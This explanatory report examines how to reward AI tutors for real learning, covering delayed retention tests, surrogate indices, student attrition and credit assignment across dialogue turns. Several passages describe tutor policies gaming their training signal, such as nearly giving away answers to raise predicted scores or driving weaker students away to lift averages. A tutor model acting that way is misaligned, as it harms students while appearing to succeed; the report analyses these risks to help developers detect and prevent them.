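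Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found the same thing in 2006 with students learning short prose passages. Some students reread a passage, while others tried to write down what they remembered of it. Five minutes later, the rereading group recalled 81% of the passage's ideas and the recall group 75%. After a week, the rereading group recalled 42% and the recall group 56%. A tutor would therefore learn to have students reread if it were rewarded for the five-minute score, but to quiz them if it were rewarded for the one-week score. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) draws on this finding in the design of CourseChat, a campus tutor that asks students to attempt practice questions. The paper leaves open whether these questions improve retention among CourseChat's students.

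This result is evidence against relying on a same-day test. The students took the five-minute test without help, so it avoided the usual fault of practice scores, but it still favoured the worse method.

More often, an early score misleads because the student still has help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known example, an experiment with Turkish high-school students. One group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that teachers had helped to design, which offered hints instead of answers, and a third had neither. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and the model it tested is now several generations old.

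| Compared with students without AI | Practice, with AI available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

A developer who had rewarded practice scores would have chosen the hint-giving chatbot over the plain one, which was also the better choice judging by exam scores. But both chatbots also looked far better than no AI in practice, and this was not true on the exam. An early signal can therefore rank two tutors correctly and still be misleading about how much either teaches.

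In the trial reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, half of the middle-school students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among students without AI, this rule raised the share who reached such a streak in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference on the test a week later. Some students may have reached the streak by guessing or by getting used to one kind of question. Many learning platforms treat such streaks as mastery, and a tutor rewarded for them could have looked very successful in this trial without improving what students remembered.

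### What trials with a later test have found

The review by Adak and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, shows how rare later tests are among its 88 studies:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching, beyond whether answers were correct | 77 |
| Any effect on a learner or a task | 34 |
| Learning gains in real people | 10 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

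Many of the 88 did not set out to measure learning; some, for example, only built a model of the student or a way of scoring tutors' messages. But even among the 34 that looked for an effect, fewer than a third measured human learning gains.

A few trials that fall outside such counts, or are too recent for them, tested the same people twice without AI, so their early and late results can be compared. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI. Students who could use it scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The later difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and the study was too small to show whether the advantage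 had shrunk.

A smaller experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found harm instead. The 29 students with AI scored 41% on a quiz about the work they had just submitted, compared with 53% for the 26 without it. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the two groups forgot at the same rate.

AI helped in one trial and hurt in the other, but in both, the effect was in the same direction on the first-day unaided test as on the later one. This is encouraging for same-day rewards, though both trials compared having AI with not having it. A developer usually wants to compare two versions of a tutor, which may differ in ways that affect memory, such as how often they quiz students on old material.

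Contractor and Reyes also found signs that the early test can miss differences between the effects of different ways of using AI. Students who had the AI do the work for them scored 0.29 SD above the control group on the first test and 0.24 SD below it a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations scored 0.34 SD above the control group at first and 0.24 SD above it after a week. But students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them.

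Longer delays also make the score harder to attribute to the tutor, because the student keeps learning and forgetting after the tutoring ends. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after an AI-assisted session in which they attempted problems before being taught. Whether the gains lasted depended on how the later practice was organized. A tutor rewarded for the seven-week score would get credit or blame for that practice too. If the developer assigns the practice at random, it adds noise but not bias to the comparison between tutors, so the comparison needs more students.

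### What the tests cost

A retention test needs questions that are new to students but as hard as the earlier ones. Northcutt and colleagues had former GRE writers and experienced tutors prepare two 27-question tests for each part of the exam. Each question on one test matched a question on the other in format, subtopic and difficulty. A separate group of question writers checked the difficulty, and the team replaced seven pairs of maths questions with harder ones. About half of the students took one test first and the rest took the other first, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't be mistaken for learning. The team avoided old GRE questions because they might have been in the models' training data.

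A retention test would need a third set of questions, in addition to those for the pre-test and post-test. Training a tutor all year would require new sets regularly, because students share questions and later models may train on any that become public.

Transfer tests don't require a delay, but they are harder to write and often harder to mark. The problems must differ enough from the lesson to test more than memory, but not so much that they test something the tutor never taught. Contractor and Reyes measured understanding partly through essays, including a new one on the same topic a week later. They used ratings from 286 graders, who each marked five essays, for a total of 1,430 ratings of about 416 essays. A language model also marked the essays.

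Class time can be a bigger obstacle than money. The later test in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* had only four questions but was designed to take 15 to 20 minutes of another lesson. For 6,000 students, that is 1,500 to 2,000 student hours. Two questions covered a topic the student had practised, and two covered a topic they hadn't. Students in the basic version of the platform, with neither AI nor the streak rule, got only 0.108 more questions right on the practised topic. A lesson of about 50 minutes therefore added roughly that much to a score out of two, and the difference between two ways of teaching the lesson would probably be even smaller.

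Students also need supervision during tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths scores from before and after the release of ChatGPT. On word problems, which chatbots can easily solve, scores fell in supervised tests but seemed to rise in unsupervised ones. A tutor rewarded for unsupervised scores could get credit for answers that students got from another chatbot.

Students can break the rules even on a supervised test. Contractor and Reyes had two people watching each lab, but students in the AI group were still more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding everyone who later admitted breaking the rules reduced the measured benefit of AI from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Northcutt and colleagues tested students online, recorded each time a student left the test page, and excluded anyone who left more than ten times.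 They acknowledge that this can't rule out outside help.

People outside a classroom usually expect payment. Northcutt and colleagues offered $50 per session, or about $123,000 for the 2,469 sessions in their analysis. Their cheapest AI tutor cost less than 7 cents per session to run, so the student's payment was more than 700 times the cost of the tutoring. Contractor and Reyes offered $5 to students who attended only the first session and $50 to those who attended both, and 97% came back. Including $3,000 in prizes, they spent about $65 per returning student, excluding staff pay.

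Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two ways of teaching takes 6,400 students. At $50 a student, one such comparison would cost $320,000, and training requires many.

Using exams that schools already hold would save class time and payments, but a developer would need an agreement with each school or district to match students' exam results with their tutoring records. These exams also take place only once or twice a year and cover much that the tutor never taught, so one semester's result would be very weak evidence of how well a tutor taught fractions in three hours.

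### Predicting the later score

Economists have the same problem with programmes whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several early results into a prediction of the late one. Applied to a tutor, it would work like this:

1. The developer gathers records of past students who took a later test, along with their early results, such as a same-day test and success on the next topic.
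2. A statistical model learns to predict the later score from the early results. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. The developer randomly assigns new students to the old tutor or the new one and records only their early results.
4. The model predicts a later score for each new student. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect of the new tutor.

Suppose that, among past students, each extra point on the same-day test predicted 0.5 points on the 30-day test, and each extra point of success on the next topic predicted 0.2. If the new tutor raised the same-day score by 6 points and next-topic success by 5, the estimated effect after 30 days would be

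(0.5 × 6) + (0.2 × 5) = 4 points

The weights come from data, not from experts' judgement as in the CK-12 reward.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California whose results they already knew. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using data from three other places. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the average effect over nine years, and the standard error was 35% smaller than when they estimated the effect from the real long-term data. The prediction can be more precise because it leaves out later variation unrelated to the programme.

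*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the three assumptions the method needs. Unconfoundedness means that the groups taught by the old and new tutors don't differ systematically in other ways, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy means that the tutor affects the later score only through the early results in the index. Comparability means that the same early results predict the same later score for new students as for past ones.

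Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to accept. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller classes, which may raise children's later earnings by improving skills that test scores don't measure.

Roediger and Karpicke's experiment shows how badly the prediction can fail. Students who reread the passage scored 81% after five minutes and 42% after a week. Suppose an index is built only from these students, and that among them each extra point on the early test predicted half a point on the later one. If a new tutor quizzes students instead, and they score 75% on the early test, the index predicts 42 − (0.5 × 6) = 39% after a week, 3 points worse than rereading. The quizzed students in the experiment actually scored 56%, 14 points better than rereading, because quizzing helped memory in a way the early test didn't measure.

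Adding more early measures might help, such as how often the student had to recall something without looking. But the past data may also mislead because motivated students tend both to do well on the day and to revise at home. This makes the early score a stronger predictor of the later one than it would be if a tutor had raised it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates. It can even hide the harm when a change improves the early results but worsens the later one.

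A developer can't detect such a failure from the usual data, because the past students had no access to the new tutor and the new students haven't taken the later test. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy then has no testable consequences. The developer can check it only by giving the later test to some of the students who used the new tutor.

### What online companies have learned

Companies that run large websites have far more experience with this problem than schools do, because they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from such companies, agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after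 two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), a study of 200 tests at Netflix, concludes that running more and shorter experiments is probably worth the loss of reliability.

The exceptions are a concern for anyone training a tutor. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When the company sent another group only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Like clickbait, a tutor that hands over answers pleases students at first but serves them badly later, while a tutor that makes them work looks worse at first.

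The workshop participants also found that a complicated index often does no better than an early measurement of the outcome itself, which is easier to explain. For a tutor, that measurement would be an unaided same-day test on new problems. However, the participants noted that early measurements do poorly for new products and radical changes, and most language-model tutors are still one or the other.

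Companies have also used an index to train a policy, which is closer to what a tutor developer wants. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company wanted to raise its revenue over 18 months by choosing which customers to target. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that a policy trained on a surrogate index did about as well as one trained on the true long-term results.

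That is good evidence that an index can work as a reward, at least for a simple choice. A language model that writes whole conversations has many more ways to raise its predicted score, and over thousands of updates it will drift towards the easiest. For example, if the index includes success on the next question, the tutor may learn to give hints that nearly reveal the answer. Training would then have made the prediction wrong, even though it was accurate for the students in the original data.

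### Testing a random few

A developer can catch this by giving the later test to a random sample of students and using the index for everyone else. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) mentions work by Kallus and Mao on experiments in which researchers observe the late outcome for only some participants.

Suppose 5,000 students use a new tutor and the index predicts an average of 64% on the 30-day test. The developer tests 500 of them, chosen at random. Their predicted average is also 64%, but they average 60.5% on the test, so the developer lowers the estimate for all 5,000 by 3.5 points.

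If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the real scores, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from testing 890 students without an index. The developer then saves nearly 400 tests, or almost $20,000 at $50 each. The sample has to be random, since volunteers may remember more than other students, and it stays random only if the students selected take the test.

The correction applies to the average, so it doesn't give the tutor a better reward for each conversation. To improve the reward, the developer has to refit the index using the new students' scores. Training could then use the index for daily updates, with a monthly check against real scores. If the predictions rise while the real scores fall, the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the tutor and repair the index before continuing.

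Detecting a difference of 0.15 SD between two copies of a tutor takes about 360 students per copy, with a good pre-test adjustment. At $50 per student, a monthly check of this size would cost $36,000 each time, or $432,000 a year. It would usually miss a loss of 0.05 SD, and a tutor that lost that much every month would be 0.6 SD worse by the end of the year. Comparing each new copy with the original tutor as well as last month's would help, because the accumulated loss would reach a detectable 0.15 SD after three months.

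### What would show that early signals are enough

No existing trial has compared early and late scores across several AI tutors. Such a trial could randomly assign students to six tutors that differ in ways likely to affect memory. For example, one might return to old material throughout the lesson, another might explain each topic once and move on, and a third might give away answers freely. Every student would take an unaided test the same day and another after 30 days. Both tests would include familiar and new kinds of problems, and the platform would record students' practice.

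Researchers could then repeat the Riverside check. For each of the six tutors in turn, they would hide the 30-day scores, build an index from the other five tutors' data, and see how well it predicts the hidden scores. They should also see how well the same-day test alone predicts them, to learn whether the index adds anything. With 360 students per tutor, or 2,160 in all, the trial could detect differences of about 0.15 SD between any two tutors. At the $65 a student that Contractor and Reyes spent, it would cost about $140,000, plus the cost of staff and of writing the tests.

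The trial should then train a seventh tutor on the index until its predicted score is well above the others'. If its students' actual scores after 30 days rise by about as much as predicted, developers can reasonably train on early signals and measure 30-day scores only as an occasional check. If the index predicts well for the six ordinary tutors but badly for this one, developers can use it to compare tutors but should not train them on it.

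## Students who leave or never take the test

The later a test comes, the fewer students take it. Students often leave because of how the tutoring is going, so a policy can raise its average reward by losing the students who would have shown the smallest gains. If the missing students were a random selection, the developer would only have less data.

Suppose 100 students use a tutor. Fifty gain two points on the test and 50 gain nothing, so the average gain is 1.0. An update then makes the tutor more demanding, and 40 of the students who were gaining nothing give up before the post-test. The other 60 still gain 100 points between them, so the measured average rises to 1.67. Nobody has learned more, but training reinforces the update and pushes the policy further in the same direction. Testing more students wouldn't fix this, because the same pattern of gains and dropout among 100,000 students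 would still give an average of 1.67, only with a smaller margin of error.

Students can be missing from the data in three ways:

- They never use the tutor. They may still take a school test, but their scores say nothing about how well the tutor teaches.
- They start and then stop. The platform has a record of their early sessions but usually no post-test.
- They use the tutor and skip the test. The platform has everything the tutor did and no score to reward it with.

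### Students who never start

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied 355 elementary-school pupils in two US districts who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. Among pupils expected to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the tutor's provider says benefits typically begin at around 30 minutes a week. Having a person encourage pupils added one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading scores. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor works.

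The pupils who logged on tended to have higher scores already and were less likely to receive special education. A tutor trained on their results would learn mostly from the children who needed it least. The researchers don't know why the others stayed away. Some may have found the tutor dull, but teachers may also have given them something else to do, and changing the tutor's messages would not have prevented that.

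### Students who practise without the tutor

Students who are given daily time with a tutor may not use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

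Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Detailed records for 563 of them in the second year show that 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
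|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's own question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, and students did not detectably send more messages.

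The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. Nearly all of that came in the second year, when the effect was 0.08 SD and students practised most. The gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the trial provides no evidence that Khanmigo added anything, though a small contribution is possible. Almost every student had a score, but the scores would have made a very poor reward for Khanmigo because students did most of the practice behind them without messaging the tutor.

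The trial also shows that losing students can make a programme look worse than it is. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by the last term 40% of those in the analysis had done so. Dropping them would have removed the programme's successes. Oreopoulos and Low kept every student who had ever entered the sessions, which they could do because the district tests all its students each term. About 17% of records lacked one of the two scores needed, and the share was almost the same across groups. Dropping the leavers would have changed the estimated effect very little, from 0.040 to 0.039 SD per term, but the researchers could know this only because they had the leavers' scores.

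### Students who skip the test

On a commercial platform, nobody can make students take a test. Chang and colleagues analysed 656 conversations between an AI tutor and 359 Dutch high-school students in March and April 2026, after leaving out those that ended after a single turn. Their evidence of learning was whatever exercises the student did on the platform the same day, and most did none:

| How the platform chose the tutor's instructions | Conversations followed by exercises | Exercise answers correct |
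|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions for everyone | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| The system's favourite for the subject | 19.1% | 75.3% |
| A random draw, weighted towards the system's favourites | 28.1% | 64.3% |

The random draw led the most students to practise, and those students got the fewest answers right, though neither difference is statistically significant. This is the pattern to expect when a tutor persuades weaker students to try the exercises, and a developer who rewarded exercise scores would have penalized it.

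Dividing the data by subject leaves very few conversations per subject. The system had only four history conversations and one economics conversation with its final instructions. If a fifth of conversations lead to exercises, four conversations will produce less than one exercise result on average.

Chang and colleagues used a language model to give every conversation a reward, whether or not the student does any exercises. The model reads each transcript and answers 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student corrected a mistake and whether the tutor gave help in stages. Each answer has a weight based on how well it matched experts' ratings of 138 conversations.

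This replaces the missing score with an assumption that the rating reflects learning. Conversations that led to exercises had higher ratings, 0.599 against 0.560, but that only links ratings to practising. Among conversations with the same student, accuracy in the exercises was 76% after the higher-rated ones and 70% after the lower-rated ones. With only 56 results, that difference could easily be chance. Some of the weights also look doubtful as guides to teaching. The weight for a student's curiosity is negative, so the tutor loses reward when a student asks a question that goes beyond the lesson.

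### How much loss a trial can bear

The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, judges trials by their overall attrition, the share of all participants whose outcome is missing, and their differential attrition, the gap in that share between groups. The more students a trial loses overall, the smaller the gap it may have. In an example from a brief by the US Office of Population Affairs, OPA (2023), a trial with 10% missing overall may have a gap of up to about 6 percentage points.

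Trials of programmes that may influence who drops out face a strict limit on attrition, while a lenient limit applies to programmes that probably don't. According to FHI 360's *Gearing up to address attrition*, a trial whose groups' dropout rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points can lose 55% of its participants and still meet the strict limit, or 65% under the lenient one. The strict limit should apply to tutoring trials, since bad tutoring is an obvious reason to leave.

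The Python course in Taipei passes comfortably. Chung and colleagues enrolled 1,047 students and analysed 770. Of the 277 left out, 94 had no exam score. The researchers excluded the rest, 29 students suspected of cheating and 154 final-year students whose course was well under way before the adaptive program started working. The two study groups lost almost equal shares, 26.7% and 26.2%. Including the final-year students lowers the estimated benefit from 0.15 to 0.11 SD, which is no longer statistically significant.

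The demanding tutor in the opening example would fail these limits. If the old version lost nobody and the new one lost 40 students in 100, the gap would be 40 points. But training could raise the measured gain within these limits without improving the teaching. Suppose that under each of two policies, 50 of 100 students gain nothing and 50 gain two points. One policy loses 40 of the students who gain nothing, and the other loses 40 of those who gain two points. Both lose 40%, so there is no gap and the trial meets even the strict limit. The measured averages are 1.67 and 0.33, although the two policies teach equally well.

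Such a mismatch would be an accident in an ordinary trial, but training makes it much more likely, because each update favours whatever raised the measured average, including the loss of students who were doing badly. Attrition limits are therefore a useful check on the final trial of a finished tutor, but they protect much less during training.

### Five remedies and what each assumes

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for every student who quits, such as the 8 points that Ruan and colleagues used. This gives the right average only if the score assigned to quitters equals their average gain. In the opening example they gained nothing, so the correct reward for each is zero, and the average is 1.0. With a penalty of 8, the average would be (100 − 320) / 100 = −2.2. A tutor that kept all 100 students entertained but taught them nothing would score zero, so training would select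 it over one that taught 50 students something.

A penalty for quitting can also punish success. In Tennessee, students left the sessions because they had caught up.

Another approach, which Oreopoulos and Low used, is to average the results of everyone assigned to a tutor, whether or not they used it. A tutor can't improve this average by driving students away, because those who leave still count. The developer needs a score for nearly everyone, so the method deals with students who never start or who stop, but not with those who skip the test. It works best where a school tests all its pupils anyway.

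Counting everyone also shrinks the measured effect. If 40% of students never open the tutor, a benefit of 0.05 SD for those who use it becomes 0.03 SD across the whole group. With a good pre-test adjustment, detecting the smaller effect requires about 8,900 students per group instead of 3,200.

One way to undo the dilution is to divide the effect by the share of students who took part. Oreopoulos and Low do this to get from 0.08 SD for all assigned students in the second year to 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls 0.14 the number he wants to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The calculation assumes that the programme helps students only while they are in the sessions. If those who left kept some of the benefit, the true figure is lower. The adjusted figure would also be a risky reward, since a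 policy could raise it by reducing the number of participants.

When some scores are missing for good, a developer can give more weight to the students who resemble the missing ones. Suppose the 50 students who gained nothing all had low pre-test scores, and ten of them took the post-test. Each had a one-in-five chance of being observed, so each counts five times. The 50 stronger students all took the test and count once:

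(50 × 2 + 10 × 5 × 0) / (50 + 10 × 5) = 1.0

The weights recover the true average because the pre-test identifies the kind of student who leaves. The method assumes that, among students who look alike in the data, those who took the test gained as much as those who didn't. If the students who left were instead bored, and nothing in the records distinguished them from the rest, every student would appear to have a 60% chance of taking the test. They would all get the same weight, and the average would stay at 1.67.

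Weighting also fails if some kinds of student never take the test, because there are no scores from similar students to represent them. If only one in 50 students of a given kind takes it, that student's score counts 50 times, including whatever part of it is due to luck.

Worst-case bounds avoid guessing who the missing students are. The developer fills in every missing score with the lowest plausible value, then with the highest, and reports the range. If no student could lose more than two points or gain more than four, the average in the example lies between

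(100 − 40 × 2) / 100 = 0.2 and (100 + 40 × 4) / 100 = 2.6

The range includes the old tutor's 1.0, so the developer can't conclude that the new tutor is better. That conclusion is correct, and it assumes only limits on how much a single student can gain. But when most scores are missing, the range is too wide to be useful. With the standard instructions in the Dutch deployment, about 20% of conversations led to exercises, with 71% of answers correct. If the other students could have scored anything from 0% to 100%, the average for everyone could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

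A cautious developer could use the lower bound as the reward. This penalizes the model for every missing student by assigning that student the worst plausible score. Like other penalties for missing students, it can reward the model more for keeping students than for teaching them.

The most reliable remedy is to find some of the missing students and test them. In the example, the developer could choose ten of the 40 at random and pay them to take the post-test. They would turn out to have gained nothing, and the estimate for all 100 would be

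(60 × 1.67 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 1.0

Following up a random sample of the missing students works even if they left for reasons nobody recorded. It assumes that nearly everyone in the sample takes the test, and does so about as long after the tutoring as the other students did, since a later test would also measure forgetting. If 400 of 1,000 students were missing, following up 100 of them at $50 each would cost $5,000, compared with $20,000 for all 400.

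Turnout is the main worry. Nearly all the students Contractor and Reyes paid came back, but they had already attended a first session in a lab. Teenagers who quit a tutor out of boredom may be much harder to persuade. If half of those chosen refuse, the developer again has to guess their results, though the guess affects only the estimate for the 40% of students who were missing to begin with.

### How to find out whether a remedy works

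To test these remedies fairly, researchers need scores for every student, including those whose scores would normally be missing. A district that tests everyone, like the one in Tennessee, could provide them. Researchers would randomly assign students to several tutors, including a strict one that many are likely to abandon, and offer an optional test on the platform shortly before the compulsory one. They would then hide the compulsory scores of students who skipped the optional test, apply each remedy to the remaining scores, and compare the results with the true averages from all the compulsory scores.

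The missing scores need to result from students' own choices. If the researchers hid scores at random, even the uncorrected average would be about right, and every remedy would seem to work. To test paid follow-up, the researchers would invite a random sample of the students who skipped the optional test to another optional test, then reveal the compulsory test scores of only those who came.

A remedy could pass this check and still fail in training, where the policy may gradually exploit any remaining error. The researchers should train one policy with the remedy and another only on the scores of students who took the optional test, then freeze both and try them on new students who all take a compulsory test. About 360 students per policy would be enough to detect a difference of 0.15 SD. The remedy worked if the policy trained with it produces the higher average score among all students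 assigned to it.

Developers who can't run such a trial can at least record, at every update, what share of students have a score and how those students did on the pre-test. If the reward rises while that share falls or the scored students' pre-test average changes, developers should find and test some of the missing students before training further.

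## Which action deserves the credit

Even when every student takes the test, the developer gets one score per student for everything that came before it. A session may contain 20 messages from the tutor, and a semester may contain dozens of sessions. The student also has teachers, homework, parents, friends and other AI tools. Credit assignment means working out which of these raised or lowered the score.

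### Turns within a dialogue

Suppose a tutor sends Mira ten messages. Nine help and one confuses her, but she still gains more than average. If the whole dialogue gets one reward, training makes all ten messages more likely, including the confusing one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward their tutor this way, and so do Macina and colleagues, whose dialogues can run to 22 turns.

Both projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The program runs several dialogues from the same starting point and calculates for each one

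advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage determines the size and direction of the update. *PEARL* fixes the simulated student's initial mastery and cognitive profile within each group, so differences in reward can come only from what the tutor wrote and chance.

A developer can't reset a real student in this way and would have to compare different students. About half the variation in their post-test scores would remain even after a good adjustment for pre-test scores, and in a group of eight, that remaining variation would hide almost any effect of the tutor's wording.

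With enough students, the differences between them average out, but a single message may have a very small effect. If a good session raises scores by 0.2 SD and its 20 messages contribute equally, each adds 0.01 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take about 80,000 students per group, even with pre-test adjustment. If one well-timed question produced half of the gain, detecting its effect would take only about 800 students per group.

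Some evidence suggests that a few decisions matter much more than the rest. A study of tutoring-system data developed a way to identify the critical decisions in a sequence, and found that following the policy only at those decisions worked as well as following it throughout. However, that policy chose between set teaching activities, and it is unknown whether the outcome of a conversation also depends mostly on a few messages.

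Another approach compares possible replies at the same point in a conversation. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) collects several candidate replies for each turn, from human tutors and various language models. A separate model, trained to imitate students in dialogues, predicts whether each reply would lead the student to answer correctly in the next message. GPT-4o also checks each reply against a set of teaching principles. Training then makes the tutor favor replies like the good candidates over replies like the poor ones.

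This gives each message its own reward, but it replaces the final test with a prediction of whether the student's next answer will be correct. A tutor can raise the predicted chance of a correct answer by nearly giving the answer away, so the check on teaching principles is needed. The trained tutor significantly increased this predicted chance, and its teaching quality was comparable to GPT-4o's. The result depends on how well the student model predicts real students' reactions, and *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* calls for work with real students.

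### Splitting one score into steps

A developer who wants to keep the final test can try to infer how much each step contributed to it. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, train a neural network to do this. For each step t, the network receives a description of the student's state, s, and the tutor's action, a, and predicts a reward, f(s, a). Training reduces the gap between the sum of these predictions and the observed total, R:

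loss = (R − [f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(s_T, a_T)])²

Suppose Mira gets a hint, then a worked example, then a short quiz, and her score rises by 6 questions. If the network predicts gains of 1, 1 and 2 for the three steps, the sum is 4 and the loss is (6 − 4)² = 4. Predictions of 2, 2 and 2 would bring the loss to zero, but so would 0, 6 and 0, or 5, −1 and 2. Her total gain gives only one equation for three unknowns, so it cannot determine which split is right.

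Other students' sessions can help narrow down how much each step contributed if they contain different mixtures of steps. Suppose a second student gets two hints and a quiz and gains 4 questions, and a third gets one hint and two quizzes and gains 5. If each kind of step is always worth the same, the only split that fits all three students is 1 question for a hint, 3 for a worked example and 2 for a quiz.

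A small change in one student's score can change this answer. If the third student had been unlucky with one question and gained 4 instead of 5, the best fit would make hints and quizzes equally valuable, at 1.33 each. If the tutor had given every student exactly one hint, one example and one quiz, we couldn't tell how much each contributed, even with a million perfectly measured scores.

The sum also assumes that each step contributes separately, but a hint may be useful only if the student then gets a chance to apply it. InferNet has no memory of earlier steps, so it can account for this only if the description of the student includes them.

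*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* (Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that handles the ambiguity more cautiously. It uses Gaussian processes, which start from an assumption about which rewards are plausible and adjust it to fit the data. Similar steps start with similar expected rewards, and the observed total is treated as the sum of the steps' rewards plus luck. Suppose that, before seeing Mira's score, the method expects each of her three steps to be worth 0 with a variance of 1, and treats the steps as unrelated. If luck has a variance of 3, as much as the three steps combined, the method credits each step with 1 question and attributes the other 3 to luck. It also reports how uncertain each estimate is.

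Researchers can check such methods in games, where the true reward for each step is known. In one of Sanz Ausin and colleagues' tests, a player crosses a grid of 14 by 7 squares, gaining points on some and losing them on others. A simple learning algorithm given only the final total did no better than chance. With rewards inferred by InferNet, it did as well as with the true ones. Across 40 Atari games, learning from the inferred rewards worked better than learning from the final total in 32, and at least as well as learning from the true step rewards in eight.

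Inferred rewards take more data, though. When the algorithm learned from recorded grid games, it needed about 10 games with the true rewards but around 150 with inferred ones. Azizsoltani and colleagues found that their errors on a similar grid stopped shrinking after about 100 games, partly because some squares allowed only one move. A tutor that always gives one hint, one example and one quiz poses the same problem.

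Teaching has been a harder test. Azizsoltani and colleagues studied a logic tutoring program that decides whether to show students a worked example or have them solve the problem themselves. Using five years of records from 786 students, with more than 19 such decisions per student, they trained one policy on delayed rewards and another on inferred ones. They then compared each policy with random choices in a university course. Neither produced better learning overall than choosing at random.

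Among students with higher starting scores, the 20 given the inferred-reward policy did better than the 22 given random choices (p = 0.024). Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, report the same experiments and suggest that inferred rewards were crucial. That conclusion is too strong for so few students, especially since the delayed-reward policy was tried in a different semester. Random choice was also a good baseline, because alternating examples and problems is a sound way to teach. The same laboratory later used a neural network to infer the rewards and reported better learning in less time in two classroom studies, so the method may still be useful for choices of this kind. HOPE, a method for judging new policies from logged data, also builds on inferred rewards.

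### Fewer choices and better examples

Credit is easier to assign when the same actions recur. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, the policy chooses among a few high-level moves, so each move recurs often. If a tutor makes 20 choices among four moves in each of 1,000 sessions, it uses each move an average of 5,000 times. There are still only 1,000 scores, but each helps estimate the value of four moves instead of thousands of different messages.

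In conversations with simulated students, this approach improved long-term outcomes by 50% compared with tutors that relied on prompts alone. The evidence does not extend to real students. The approach also averages over differences between uses of the same move. If half of a tutor's hints are excellent and half are confusing, "give a hint" will look mediocre, and the policy may learn to avoid hints instead of learning to write better ones.

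A developer can also skip the calculation of rewards and imitate what successful students did. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used records from a probability tutor in which students chose for themselves whether to solve a problem alone, study a worked example or solve it together with the tutor. The program learned from the choices of 244 students, giving each choice a weight that depended on the student's normalized gain:

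weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−3z))

Here z is how many standard deviations the student's gain was above or below the average. Choices by a student one standard deviation above average have a weight of 0.95, and those by a student one standard deviation below have 0.05, so the first student's choices count about 20 times as much.

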